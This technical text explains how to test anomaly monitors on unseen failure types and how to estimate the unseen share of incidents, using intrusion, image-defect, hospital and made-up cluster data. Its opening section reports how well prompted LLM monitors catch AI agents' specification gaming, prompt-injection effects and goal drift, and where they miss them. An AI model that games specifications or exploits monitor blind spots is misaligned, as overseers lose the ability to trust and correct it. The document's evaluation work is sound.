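The prompted models caught most of the specification gaming, but they also flagged about half or more of the honest responses. When asked to quote evidence for its verdict, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 5% of the gaming and flagged 75% of the honest responses. With labelled examples in the prompt, it missed 15% and flagged 56%. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one type of error for the other.

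These false alarm rates may overstate the problem in production. The gaming tasks contain deliberate temptations, such as a bonus for finishing today, and a monitor may flag an honest response because the task itself looks suspicious. Ordinary requests rarely contain such temptations. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of systems in which several agents work together, found even larger differences between anomaly types with GPT-4o, released in 2024. GPT-4o with a prompt caught 93% of biased runs (with a false positive rate of 11%) but only 21% of runs with invented facts (6%). An autoencoder trained on normal runs caught 65% of each, with false positive rates of 33% for biased runs and 12% for invented facts.

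GPT-4o flagged 97% of the runs affected by instructions an attacker had planted on a web page, but it also flagged 87% of normal runs. The autoencoder flagged 94% of the affected runs and 6% of the normal ones. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because the researchers trained a separate one for each application and used labelled failures to set its threshold.

Dubey found a similar pattern in August 2026 using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor. It detected 55% of agent failures and raised false alarms on 5% of normal runs. It caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had absorbed corrupted content. A monitor trained only on normal runs caught all the corrupted-content cases in the same data. The figures for individual failure types are rough because the labelled subset had only 161 distinct prompts, but they suggest that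 running both kinds of monitor would cover more types than running either alone.

High recall on outside data does not by itself show that prompted models handle new anomaly types. In *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 91% of 3,802 anomalous trajectories from a security benchmark and all 184 failures in a set of logs from multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal trajectories, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. DeepSeek-V3.2 also caught all 184 failures, but its precision on Advani's own test data was 77%, which implies false alarms on about a quarter of normal trajectories.

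According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI ran a monitor on tens of millions of its internal coding agents' trajectories over five months. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had not reported. But as with Anthropic's set of real cases, the comparison leaves out anything that nobody noticed.

OpenAI's published incidents include one clear example of uneven detection, the hospital data case. Forlini reports that an automated grader marked some of the responses in that case correct and others incorrect. OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it added that week only months after they happened. It has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, so some of the delay may have come from unmonitored activity.

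## Testing a monitor on anomaly types held out of training

A *held-out-type test* estimates a monitor's recall on unseen anomaly types, which an ordinary test set cannot do. The builder excludes every example of one or more known types from training and uses those examples only for evaluation. The known types substitute for types that have yet to occur, since nobody can test a monitor on those.

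### How to run the test

1. Fix the taxonomy and pick one anomaly type to hold out.
2. Remove every example of that type from the training data, including any that sit unlabelled among the normal cases.
3. Train the monitor from scratch on what is left. A monitor updated from an earlier version may already have learned from the type.
4. Set the threshold on normal cases that the monitor did not train on, at the false positive rate that operators will accept.
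5. Measure recall on the held-out type at that threshold.
6. Put the type back, hold out the next one, and repeat until you have tested every type.
7. Report recall and the number of examples for each type, along with the mean and the worst result.

Suppose the operators of the made-up computing cluster hold out each of their three training types in turn. After training on the other two, the monitor catches 60% of network losses, 25% of machine crashes and 5% of disk overloads, a mean of 30%. With an unseen share of 40% and 99% recall on seen types, overall recall would be about 71% if production's unseen types are like the average held-out type, and 61% if they are like the worst. The test may be slightly pessimistic, because each test monitor is trained on two types and the deployed one will be trained on three. With 20 types, training on one fewer would hardly matter.

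The worst result can be misleading because small samples produce bad results by chance. If a monitor's true recall is 80% on each of nine types, and each type is tested with ten examples, there is a 69% chance that measured recall will be 60% or less on at least one type.

Two extra training runs help interpret the results. Adding the held-out type to the training data shows how much recall depends on having examples of it. Training the same monitor only on normal data shows whether the other labelled anomalies helped or hurt recall, a difference that Ye and colleagues defined as relative scoring bias.

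### Network intrusion detection

Researchers who build detectors of network attacks met the problem early. The UCI KDD Archive's *KDD Cup 1999 Data* (1999) describes a competition to distinguish attacks from normal connections in data from a simulated military network. According to the task description on OpenML, a site that hosts machine-learning datasets, the training data had 24 attack types and the test data had 14 more, so type coverage was 63% (24 of 38). The description sorts attacks into four broad categories, such as probing and denial of service, and the training data probably covered all four.

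The dataset is a poor guide to real networks. FKIE-CAD's *kdd cup 1999*, a page by a German cyber-security research group, explains that simulation artefacts often made attacks easy to recognise in the original traffic, and that the competition version fixed some of these problems. The page also reports many duplicate records, which favoured detectors that did well on the most repeated ones.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to what it has seen than at finding something new. They thought training only on normal traffic does not solve this problem, because it assumes a closed world in which anything missing from the training data is an attack.

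In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) used UNSW-NB15, a dataset of about 2.5 million simulated network connections with nine classes of attack. They held out each attack class in turn and trained a small neural network and a random forest (a vote among 50 decision trees) on normal traffic and the other eight classes. The table gives recall on the held-out class.

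| Held-out attack class | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 20% | 15% |
| Analysis | 84% | 81% |
| Exploits | 90% | 94% |
| Reconnaissance | 92% | 89% |
| Denial of service | 93% | 97% |
| Generic | 96% | 59% |
| Shellcode | 97% | 91% |
| Worms | 98% | 100% |
| Backdoor | 99% | 100% |
| Mean | 86% | 81% |

With Fuzzers held out of training, both models missed at least 80% of these attacks, which send a program large amounts of random input to find its weak points. Reporting only the mean would have hidden this failure, and accuracy hides it even more. The neural network still classified 97% of all test connections correctly, because most connections are normal.

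Sarhan and colleagues did not fix the false positive rate. The random forest's rate was 0.06% when they held out Fuzzers and between 0.33% and 0.38% in the other eight runs. Without Fuzzers in training, the forest flagged less of everything, so some of the lost recall came from a stricter threshold. The lower rate also suggests that Fuzzers resemble normal traffic, since learning to catch them produces more false alarms. Setting the threshold on normal data, as in step 4, would have separated the effect of the stricter threshold from the effect of Fuzzers being unfamiliar.

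Which unseen type is hardest to detect also depends on the monitor's input features. Sarhan and colleagues repeated the test on the same recorded traffic with a different set of 43 measurements per connection. The neural network's recall on held-out Fuzzers rose from 20% to 76%, but its recall on held-out Exploits fell from 90% to 81%. The random forest's recall rose from 15% to 51% on Fuzzers and fell from 94% to 59% on Exploits.

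To explain why some classes were harder, the researchers measured how much the training data differed from the test data when each class was left out of training. The average distance was about 0.2 for most classes, 0.5 for Fuzzers and Exploits, and 1.0 for Generic. They conclude that models miss attacks with unusual measurements, but their results support this only weakly. Generic had the largest distance, yet the neural network caught 96% of it, and both models caught at least 90% of Exploits. The distance also depends on how common a class is, because removing a large class changes the training data more than removing a small one.

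These results are much better than those of Lau and colleagues (2025), whose ordinary classifier did worse than random on two unseen network attack types. One likely reason is that Sarhan and colleagues trained on eight attack types, and Lau and colleagues on only one. Sarhan and colleagues also cite an older test in which Snort, a system that matches traffic against hand-written rules, detected 17% of 183 attacks that its rules did not cover.

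### Defects, lesions and Mars rocks

Most of the other published tests use images. In this task, which researchers call "open-set supervised" anomaly detection, a monitor trains on normal data and some known anomaly types but must also detect other types. *Deep Learning for Video Anomaly Detection* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) defines the task the same way for video and points out that earlier reviews of that field left it out.

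In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) compared detectors in two settings. In the general setting, they drew one or ten labelled anomalies at random from all the types in a dataset. In the hard setting, they drew them from a single type and removed that type from the test, so every test anomaly belonged to an unseen type. The general setting is a limited test of performance on unseen types, because four of its nine datasets have only one anomaly type and so have no unseen types to test.

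The table gives AUC in percent for three detectors on the six sets of images that appear in both settings. KDAD learns from normal images alone. DevNet is a supervised monitor that learns to score known anomalies far above normal images. DRA, the researchers' open-set detector, also trains on artificial anomalies. DevNet and DRA trained on ten labelled anomalies. KDAD's scores are from the hard setting, and its scores in the general setting differ by less than one point.

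| Images | KDAD | DevNet, general | DevNet, hard | DRA, general | DRA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet defects | 77.9 | 86.7 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 93.5 |
| Metal nut defects | 73.4 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| Fabric defects | 58.0 | 88.7 | 68.3 | 89.3 | 73.3 |
| Solar cell defects | 73.7 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 | 76.6 |
| Unusual sights on Mars | 64.4 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 84.8 | 69.5 |
| Digestive tract lesions | 40.3 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
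| Mean | 64.6 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 89.3 | 82.0 |

With ten labelled anomalies, DevNet scored ten points lower on average in the hard setting than in the general one, and DRA seven points lower. With only one, the gap disappeared. DevNet averaged 66% in the general setting and 67% in the hard one, and DRA averaged 76% in both. A single example can cover only one type in either setting, so the general setting's advantage seems to come from spreading the ten examples over several types.

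In Ding and colleagues' hard setting, DevNet and the three other supervised detectors they tested each beat KDAD on three or four of the six datasets when trained with ten labelled anomalies. This mostly contradicts the paper's claim that existing supervised detectors do worse than KDAD on most datasets in that setting. But KDAD is a weak baseline. Its AUC on digestive tract lesions was worse than random, and it scored 86% on the full MVTec collection of manufacturing defects, where a specialised normal-only method has reached about 99%. A builder who compared DevNet with a stronger normal-only detector might reach a different conclusion.

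The averages in the hard setting come from 30 train-test splits, each with a different known type. *Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (Pang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) introduced these splits a year earlier to test DevNet. Both papers report the same DevNet scores and the same KDAD scores on these splits, so the papers are not independent evidence about those two detectors.

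DevNet beat KDAD on 19 of the 30 splits and lost on 11. Its average AUC was 74%, compared with 64% for KDAD. Eight of DevNet's losses were on the Mars photographs, where the "anomalies" are things that interest geologists, such as meteorites, drill holes and veins in rock. Deep SAD, another supervised monitor, beat KDAD on only seven splits, while DRA beat KDAD on 27.

Pang and colleagues report that DevNet's advantage over KDAD is statistically significant (p = 0.014). The advantage is probably less certain than this p-value suggests, because splits of the same dataset share their normal images and most of their test anomalies. The nine Mars splits, for example, provide closer to one independent result than nine.

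In the solar cell results, AUC depended a lot on which type was known. DevNet's AUC was 80% after training on defects in polycrystalline cells and testing on monocrystalline ones, but 60% the other way round. KDAD scored 68% and 80% on the same two tests. The two "types" are kinds of solar module, not kinds of defect, so holding one out is closer to *TrajAD*'s test on a new domain than to a test on a new type of anomaly.

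### Labelled examples that added almost nothing

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, ran this test on three-dimensional scans of machine parts such as washers, pins and screws. Their dataset has 2,400 scans from production lines and five types of defect: bulges, dents, scratches, scars and deformations. On average, the defects cover 1.2% of a defective part's scanned points. The researchers trained detectors on normal parts and a few examples of known defect types, then tested them on the remaining types.

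With five labelled examples per class, two versions of DevNet had average AUCs of 57% and 65%, and two versions of DRA had 64% and 67%. The researchers' own detector reached 84.4%. It stores features of normal parts, known defects and artificial defects, and scores a new part by its distance from each group.

Most of this lead did not come from learning from known defects. A version of the same detector that used only normal parts already scored 83.1%. Adding the real defects raised this to 83.2%, a change well within the variation between runs. Artificial defects and a step that removes ambiguous features accounted for the rest. With ten labelled examples instead of five, the full detector's AUC fell slightly, to 82.7%, although it became better at locating the defective points.

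DevNet and DRA were also at a disadvantage because they were built for images, and Liang and colleagues had to adapt them to scans. On another collection of scans, the adapted versions scored about 50%, no better than chance, while the new detector scored 73%. Without the normal-only run, a reader could easily have credited the labelled defects with the new detector's 17-point lead over the best competitor, when they contributed about a tenth of a point.

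### How a held-out type leaks into training

A held-out-type test overestimates recall on unseen types if information about the held-out type still reaches the monitor, for example through a near-duplicate type in the training data. The digestive tract images have four types of lesion, but two are forms of Barrett's oesophagus and the other two are grades of oesophagitis, an inflammation. Training on one grade of oesophagitis and holding out the other barely tests the monitor on an unseen type.

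Near-duplicates of the training type did little to inflate the scores here. When Pang and colleagues trained DevNet on the milder grade of oesophagitis, 73% of the test lesions were the other grade, and the AUC was 84%. When they trained it on one form of Barrett's oesophagus, only 7% of the test lesions were the other form, and the AUC was 83%. It is generally safest to hold out whole families of related types together and to report results for single types separately.

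Anomalies can also share a trace of how researchers produced them. In the simulated network behind UNSW-NB15, particular machines launched the attacks against particular ports. Sarhan and colleagues deleted addresses, ports and timestamps before training, because a model could otherwise have recognised even an unseen class of attack by its sender. Injected server faults and synthetic agent failures carry the same risk if one tool produces all of them. A builder can check for this by running the tool without introducing a fault and seeing whether the monitor raises an alarm.

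Tuning can also leak information about the held-out types into the monitor, though this is harder to notice. Sarhan and colleagues suggest using the results of their test to adjust a model's settings and choose its input measurements. This is a sensible way to improve a monitor, but the scores on those held-out types are then no longer a fair estimate for new ones, because the builder has picked the version that happens to do best on them. A builder can avoid this by dividing the types into three groups: one for training, one for choosing between versions, and one that stays untouched until the final test. Choosing the threshold that gives the best F1 score on the test anomalies causes the same problem, because it uses the held-out type to set the threshold.

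Pretraining is the hardest source of leakage to remove. A language model pretrained on thousands of discussions of specification gaming has already been exposed to that type, even if the builder removes every labelled example before fine-tuning. The prompt can also reveal a held-out type, so the builder has to delete any rule against it before the test.

Pretraining makes the test result too optimistic if future anomalies are of kinds nobody has written about. If people have written about them, the monitor will have the same advantage in production, and the test is fair. A builder can roughly estimate the difference by testing on incidents that happened after the model's training data ends, or by comparing recall on well-documented and obscure types. If recall is much higher on the well-documented types, the average is a poor guide to how the monitor will do on kinds nobody has written about.

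### How many anomalies the test needs

A measured difference between two monitors may be an accident of the sample. Ye and colleagues prove how many cases are enough to estimate the relative scoring bias between two monitors reliably. Let n be the number of test cases, α the fraction of them that are anomalies, ε the error that the builder will tolerate, and δ the accepted chance of a larger error. Then it is enough to have

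n ≥ (8/ε²) × [ A × ((2 − α)/α)² + B/(1 − α) ]

where A = ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ). B grows as δ shrinks and also depends on how abruptly the two monitors' score distributions can change. It covers the uncertainty in setting the thresholds.

When anomalies are rare, the first part dominates and grows roughly as 1/α², so halving the share of anomalies, α, roughly quadruples the number of cases. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, the first part alone gives about 126,000 cases if half of them are anomalies, 5 million if 10% are, and 554 million if 1% are.

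These numbers are sufficient but far from necessary. In a simulation by Ye and colleagues with a fixed false positive rate, raising the share of anomalies from 1% to 20% cut the variation in the estimates by about half. For the same increase, the formula would allow for errors about 22 times smaller.

Once the threshold is fixed, a monitor either catches or misses each anomaly, and about 385 randomly chosen anomalies are enough to estimate one monitor's recall to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If anomalies make up 1% of cases, a builder has to go through about 38,500 cases to find that many. In the supercomputer data behind *RUAD*, where one sample in 2,800 is anomalous, the builder would have to go through about 1.1 million samples.

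A held-out-type test needs 385 anomalies of each type. If a type makes up 5% of anomalies, the builder has to collect about 7,700 anomalies in total to get 385 of that type. Few teams have that many, so recall estimates for rare types will usually be rough. For example, if a monitor catches 6 of the cluster's 12 machine crashes, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Even if it caught all 12, its true recall could still be 78%.

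Injecting more faults of the same types would narrow these ranges, but only for recall on those types. The theorem assumes that the test anomalies are an unbiased sample of the anomalies the monitor will face, and more examples of known types don't make those types more representative.

### Do future types resemble the held-out ones?

Recall on a held-out type predicts recall on a future type only if future types differ from known ones about as much as known types differ from each other. Experiments on existing data cannot establish this, and there are reasons to expect that held-out recall could either overestimate or underestimate future recall.

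Future anomaly types may resemble the training types more closely than the held-out ones do. According to the description of the 1999 competition, some intrusion experts believed that most new attacks were variants of known ones. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) make a similar argument about zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before the people who could fix it have discovered it. They examined 42 such attacks from a four-year period and concluded that although the vulnerability was new each time, what the attackers did with it was not necessarily new.

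Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. Attackers could send a server text that made the library fetch and run their code. Only the way in was new, since running code on someone else's server is one of the oldest goals in hacking. Many zero-day attacks belong to seen types when attacks are classified by behaviour, even though every zero-day is by definition an unseen type when they are classified by vulnerability.

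Sarhan and colleagues call their measure the "zero-day detection rate". They removed the whole class of Exploits from training, but a real monitor would already have examples of many exploits when a new one appears. In that respect, their test may be harder than the situation it represents.

Jibunoh and colleagues also argue, however, that some attacks, such as those using the Heartbleed flaw in encryption software, often look statistically normal. A monitor that does well on held-out attacks with conspicuous traffic could miss these. The researchers conclude that claims about machine learning and zero-day attacks are often overstated, and that more effort should go into finding vulnerabilities before attackers do.

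The evidence for this is limited. The study has no detection experiment, and an attack that looks familiar to an analyst may still produce unfamiliar measurements. Jibunoh and colleagues also note that Log4Shell existed for more than eight years without any report of a machine-learning detector finding it. But a network monitor detects attacks, so it would have had nothing to detect until somebody used the flaw.

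Known types are also likely to be easier to detect than unknown ones, because a builder can only hold out anomalies that someone has noticed. Attackers who can study the monitor make the problem worse by choosing behaviour it misses.

If the incident record has dates, builders can make the test more realistic by splitting the types according to when they first occurred. They train the monitor on every type that had occurred by a cut-off date and test it on the types that first occurred afterwards. The held-out types then differ from the training types as much as new types did at the time. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates also shows whether new types are becoming harder to catch.

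## Estimating how much of production the training set leaves out

Held-out-type tests estimate recall on unseen types, but overall recall also depends on u, the share of production anomalies that belong to such types. The most direct way to estimate u is to label a random sample of production anomalies and calculate the fraction whose type has no training examples. Most teams only have a log of the anomalies that somebody noticed, and an estimate from that log can be very different.

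### Counting unseen types in a random sample

The builder fixes the taxonomy, draws cases at random from production or a pilot run, labels the anomalies by type and checks each type against the training data. In the made-up computing cluster, 48 of 120 incidents were of unseen types, so the estimate of u is 40%. With n for the number of incidents, the usual 95% interval is

u ± 1.96 × √( u(1 − u) / n )

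or roughly 31% to 49%. If recall is 99% on seen types and 13% on unseen ones, that range puts overall recall anywhere from 57% to 72%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 incidents.

Even if every anomaly in a pilot belongs to a seen type, u may be above zero. After 60 such anomalies in a row, u could still plausibly be as high as 5%.

The interval is valid only if the incidents are independent, but real incidents often come in bursts, as they did at the Microsoft email service. If the cluster's 48 incidents came from only a dozen separate causes, the estimate would be much less certain than the formula implies. Counting each burst as one incident avoids the problem, but u then describes bursts instead of single incidents.

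People also disagree about which type an incident belongs to. De Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012) sorted about 1,000 incidents from a Dutch hospital into 13 categories in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, and a second researcher also sorted a random sample of them. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Having two people label part of the sample takes little extra work and shows how much u depends on who does the labelling.

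### Types that the sample itself missed

The cluster's 12 recorded types are probably not the only ones. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next incident belongs to a type that is absent from the sample. The standard estimate, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ types recorded exactly once / incidents in the sample

Three of the cluster's types occurred once, so the estimate is 3/120, or 2.5%.

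Removing each incident from the sample in turn and checking whether its type still appears among the other 119 shows why this works. The type is missing only if it occurred once, which is the case for 3 of the 120 incidents.

A type with probability p appears exactly once among n incidents with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by n, so its average value is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types, recorded or not. This sum is also the probability that an incident belongs to a type absent from n − 1 others. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a sample with one incident fewer. For the full sample, its average error is at most 1/n, or 0.8 percentage points here.

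Chance adds a larger error. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that the expected squared error in large samples is about

(1/n) × [ 2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n) ]

where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of types that occur once and twice. The cluster has three of the first and two of the second, which gives a typical error of 2.2 points on an estimate of 2.5%. The missing mass could easily be close to zero or as high as 7%.

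Guarantees that hold for any distribution of types are much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an analysis of false statements by AI models, restates one by McAllester and Ortiz. Under that guarantee, the cluster's estimate is within 47 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing that to five points would take about 10,300 incidents.

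### Why the missing mass is not u

The missing mass covers types absent from the incident sample, whereas u covers types absent from the training data. Nine of the cluster's types are in the sample but have no training examples, so u is 40% while the missing mass is only 2.5%.

Adding the two numbers would count new types twice. New types will lengthen the list of unseen types, but the 40% already includes them on average, because a random incident of a brand-new type counts towards u just as an incident of any other unseen type does. About 2.5 of the 40 percentage points come from types that nobody has recorded yet, and the other 37.5 from the nine recorded ones.

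The missing mass is needed when the training data comes from the same log as the sample. Suppose the operators train a new monitor on all 12 recorded types. A direct count would then give a u of zero, because every recorded type has training examples. The better estimate is 2.5%, the chance that the next incident is of an unrecorded type.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many types are unrecorded:

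unrecorded types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

If a type is expected to occur λ times in a sample of this size, the probability that it never occurs is about e^(−λ), that it occurs once is about λe^(−λ), and that it occurs twice is about λ²e^(−λ)/2. Summing each probability over all types gives the expected values of f₀ (the number of unrecorded types), f₁ and f₂. For these expected values, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives f₁² ≤ f₀ × 2f₂, and dividing by 2f₂ gives Chao's bound.

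For the cluster, the lower bound is 3²/(2 × 2), or 2.25 unrecorded types, which makes the total at least 14.25. Type coverage is therefore at most about 21%, compared with 25% when only recorded types are counted. The bound is exact only if all the rare types are equally common. The unrecorded types are probably rarer than the recorded ones, and there could be many more than two of them.

Both estimates depend on a few rare incidents. If one of the cluster's three incidents that are the only one of their type were really a mislabelled disk overload, the missing mass would fall from 2.5% to 1.7%, and Chao's total would fall from 14.25 types to 12.

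A small sample can also look complete when it is not, as *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) points out for event logs. If the cluster's first ten incidents had been five disk overloads, three network losses and two crashes, no type would have occurred exactly once. Both formulas would then imply that the sample was complete, although nine more types were to come.

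### Better estimates of the missing mass

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) derives an exact series for the expected missing mass, and the Good–Turing estimate is its first term. The second term subtracts f₂ divided by the number of possible pairs of incidents, which for the cluster is 2/7,140 and lowers the estimate from 2.5% to 2.47%. Using the whole series removes nearly all of the bias, but in the paper's tests the squared error stayed about the same because most of it comes from chance.

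Lee and Böhme therefore looked for formulas that reduce the effect of chance. The expected missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, and each gives a different estimator. To find one suited to a given sample, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best. A search took about seven minutes on average.

They tested the new estimators on six artificial distributions with 200 classes each. The new estimators beat Good–Turing in 88% of runs with 100 samples and in 96% of runs with 200 or 400 samples. On average, their squared error was 74% as large as Good–Turing's with 100 samples, 77% with 200, and 84% with 400. Their average squared error was higher than Good–Turing's only on the most uneven distribution with 100 samples, by 3%. This exception matters for monitors because real failure counts are often very uneven.

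Cutting the squared error by 20% cuts the typical error by about 11%. For the cluster, the error would fall from 2.2 points to about 2.0, roughly what the operators would gain by collecting a quarter more incidents. Good–Turing is accurate enough for most builders, and the quality of the sample matters far more than the choice of formula.

### Blind-spot mass

A type with a single training example counts as seen, although a monitor may learn little from one example. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, replace the yes-or-no distinction with a minimum number of examples, k. They divide a system's operating conditions into states, such as "walking, with the sensor tilted". Blind-spot mass is the probability that the next case falls in a state with too few examples:

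B(k) = sum of P(x) over all states x with fewer than k examples

With k = 1, B is the missing mass. Accuracy is a weighted average, with weight B on the blind states and 1 − B on the rest, as overall recall is a weighted average over unseen and seen types. Pal and colleagues call this a "coverage-imposed ceiling" on accuracy, but it sets a limit only when the accuracy in blind states is known or assumed. That accuracy can be high if the blind states resemble well-supported ones, as with Ye and colleagues' radio attacks.

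Pal and colleagues' main result is that 94.9% of the probability mass lies in states with fewer than five examples, both in 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions. They take the match between such different fields as evidence that large blind spots are a general property of machine learning in deployment.

The evidence is weak because the figure depends on how finely the researchers divide the states. In a second set of motion data, with 1,533 recordings, they first defined states by activity alone, which gave 14. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The average number of recordings per state therefore fell from 110 to 20.

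The 94.9% for the wrist sensors comes from an even finer division into states. It would need about 400 states with at most four recordings each to hold that share of the 1,674 recordings. In the hospital data, each state is a four-digit diagnosis code. The hospital figure implies that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred fewer than five times, so at most two codes occurred five or more times. A small sample spread over a long list of codes will always produce a high percentage, and any dataset can reach 100% if its states are fine enough.

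The published figures are also not Good–Turing estimates, despite the paper's subtitle. In its methods section, the paper estimates each state's probability as its share of the sample, so states absent from the sample get a probability of zero. This makes B(1) zero for every dataset, although Good–Turing is meant to estimate that quantity.

The correct version follows from a more general Good–Turing formula, which Lee and Böhme also give. The total probability of types that occur exactly j times is about (j + 1)fⱼ₊₁/n. Summing this over every j below k gives the share of the sample in types with 1 to k examples. The calculation in *Blind-Spot Mass* stops at k − 1, so it always leaves out types with exactly k examples, as the cluster's 120 incidents show.

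| Minimum number of examples (k) | B(k) from observed shares | B(k) from Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 13.3% |

Correcting this would change the 94.9% figures little, and could only raise them. The choice of states is the bigger problem.

A minimum number of examples per type is still useful if the builder has chosen the taxonomy for other reasons. The builder can count examples in the training set and take frequencies from a separate production sample, without estimating unrecorded types. If the cluster's monitor had only two training examples of machine crashes, a minimum of five would add the 12 machine-crash incidents to the 48 incidents of unseen types, raising the poorly covered share from 40% to 50%.

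### Why an incident log is not a random sample

Every estimate so far needs a random sample of production anomalies. Injected faults don't provide one, because engineers choose which types to inject and how often. If a benchmark has 20 injected failures of each type, no type occurs only once, so Good–Turing gives a missing mass of zero, however common unseen types are in production.

A log built from a monitor's own alarms has a different bias, since it mostly contains types the monitor already detects. Suppose the cluster's monitor flags 71 of the 72 incidents of seen types and 6 of the 48 of unseen types. Operators who labelled only these 77 alarms would estimate u at 8% instead of 40%. They would then expect an overall recall of 92%, when the real figure is about 65%.

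In principle, the operators could correct for this by dividing each count by the monitor's recall. But recall in the cluster's held-out-type test ranged from 5% to 60%, so the six flagged incidents could represent between 10 and 120 actual incidents. The corrected u would be between 12% and 63%.

Hospitals offer good evidence on how much incident logs miss, because reviewers can find unreported harm in patient records. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a review by the inspector general of the US health department, traced harm the office had already identified. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), an earlier investigation had found 299 cases of harm among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals returned surveys about 266 of the cases, and 49% of those were not in any of the hospitals'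 reporting or surveillance systems.

TechTarget reports that the inspector general's 2012 figure was even higher, at 86%. In the recent review, one common reason events went unrecorded was that staff did not consider them harm. Similarly, anomalies can be missing from a monitor's training data because nobody thinks of that kind of behaviour as an anomaly, and these are especially likely to be of an unseen type.

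Incident logs tend to miss some types much more than others, which can bias the estimate of u. A log that missed half of all incidents at random would still give a fair estimate. De Feijter and colleagues compared staff incident reports with patients' complaints and with a review of the records of patients who had died. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the mix of incident types in staff reports scored 0.32 against complaints and 0.31 against the record review.

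Diagnostic errors made up 0.8% of the items in staff reports, 9.7% in complaints and 16% in the record review. If those errors were the only unseen type, u would be between about 1% and 16%, depending on the source. Some of the difference is probably real, because the sources cover different patients, and some may be chance, because the record review contributed only 51 items. But rude behaviour by staff made up 22% of the items in complaints and 0.3% in staff reports, presumably because staff rarely report it.

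Even a perfect sample describes only the period it comes from, and the mix of types can shift quickly, as it did with PCIe failures at Meta. Builders can recalculate u on recent incidents, but a shorter period contains fewer incidents, which widens the interval.

Attackers who adapt to the monitor are a harder problem. Even if a careful estimate puts u for attacks at 5%, u could approach 100% soon afterward, and no statistical formula can predict this change from past attacks.

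### Random audits

The most reliable remedy for a biased log is to check a random sample of all cases, including those that nobody flagged. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, show how to combine such an audit with an existing log. Their example is a cancer registry in Georgia, which receives reports of breast cancers that have come back. The reports may be incomplete, so staff also reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients. The estimate of the total is

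total = logged + missed cases found by the audit × (unlogged cases in the population / unlogged cases in the audit)

Suppose the cluster ran 10,000 jobs, each with at most one incident, and the log contains the monitor's 77 alarms. The operators audit 1,000 random jobs. Eight of these are already in the log, and the audit finds four more incidents that the monitor missed. The estimated total is 77 + 4 × 9,923/992, or 117, close to the true total of 120. If all four missed incidents are of unseen types, they represent about 40 such incidents, and the estimate of u rises from 8% to 39%.

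This works however biased the log is, because the audit does not depend on it. However, rare events take many checks to find. The operators had to check 1,000 jobs to find four missed incidents, and the 95% interval for the total still runs from about 80 to 154. The formula also requires auditors to recognise every anomaly they look at. If they share the narrow definitions that kept harm out of hospital logs, the audit will miss the same types.

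### Comparing independent detection channels

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed for counting animals, can estimate how many incidents are missing from both of two incomplete logs. Suppose the cluster's users report 40 incidents and the monitor had flagged 26 of them, or 65%. If user reports are a fair sample, the monitor flags about 65% of all incidents, so its 77 alarms imply a total of about 118.

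*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses a version of this formula with a correction for small samples. With L₁ and L₂ for the sizes of the two logs, and a for the number of incidents in both:

total = (L₁ + 1)(L₂ + 1) / (a + 1) − 1

This gives 117 incidents for the cluster, with a 95% interval of 97 to 138.

The calculation depends on the two channels being independent, and they often aren't. Users tend to report the same conspicuous failures that trigger the monitor, so the logs overlap more than they would by chance. If 35 of the 40 user reports matched an alarm, the formula would give 88 incidents, with an interval of about 80 to 95. The estimate would be far below the true 120 but look more precise. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in disease registers, where the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis often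 notify the other registers too. It recommends using at least three sources so that researchers can assess how much the sources depend on one another.

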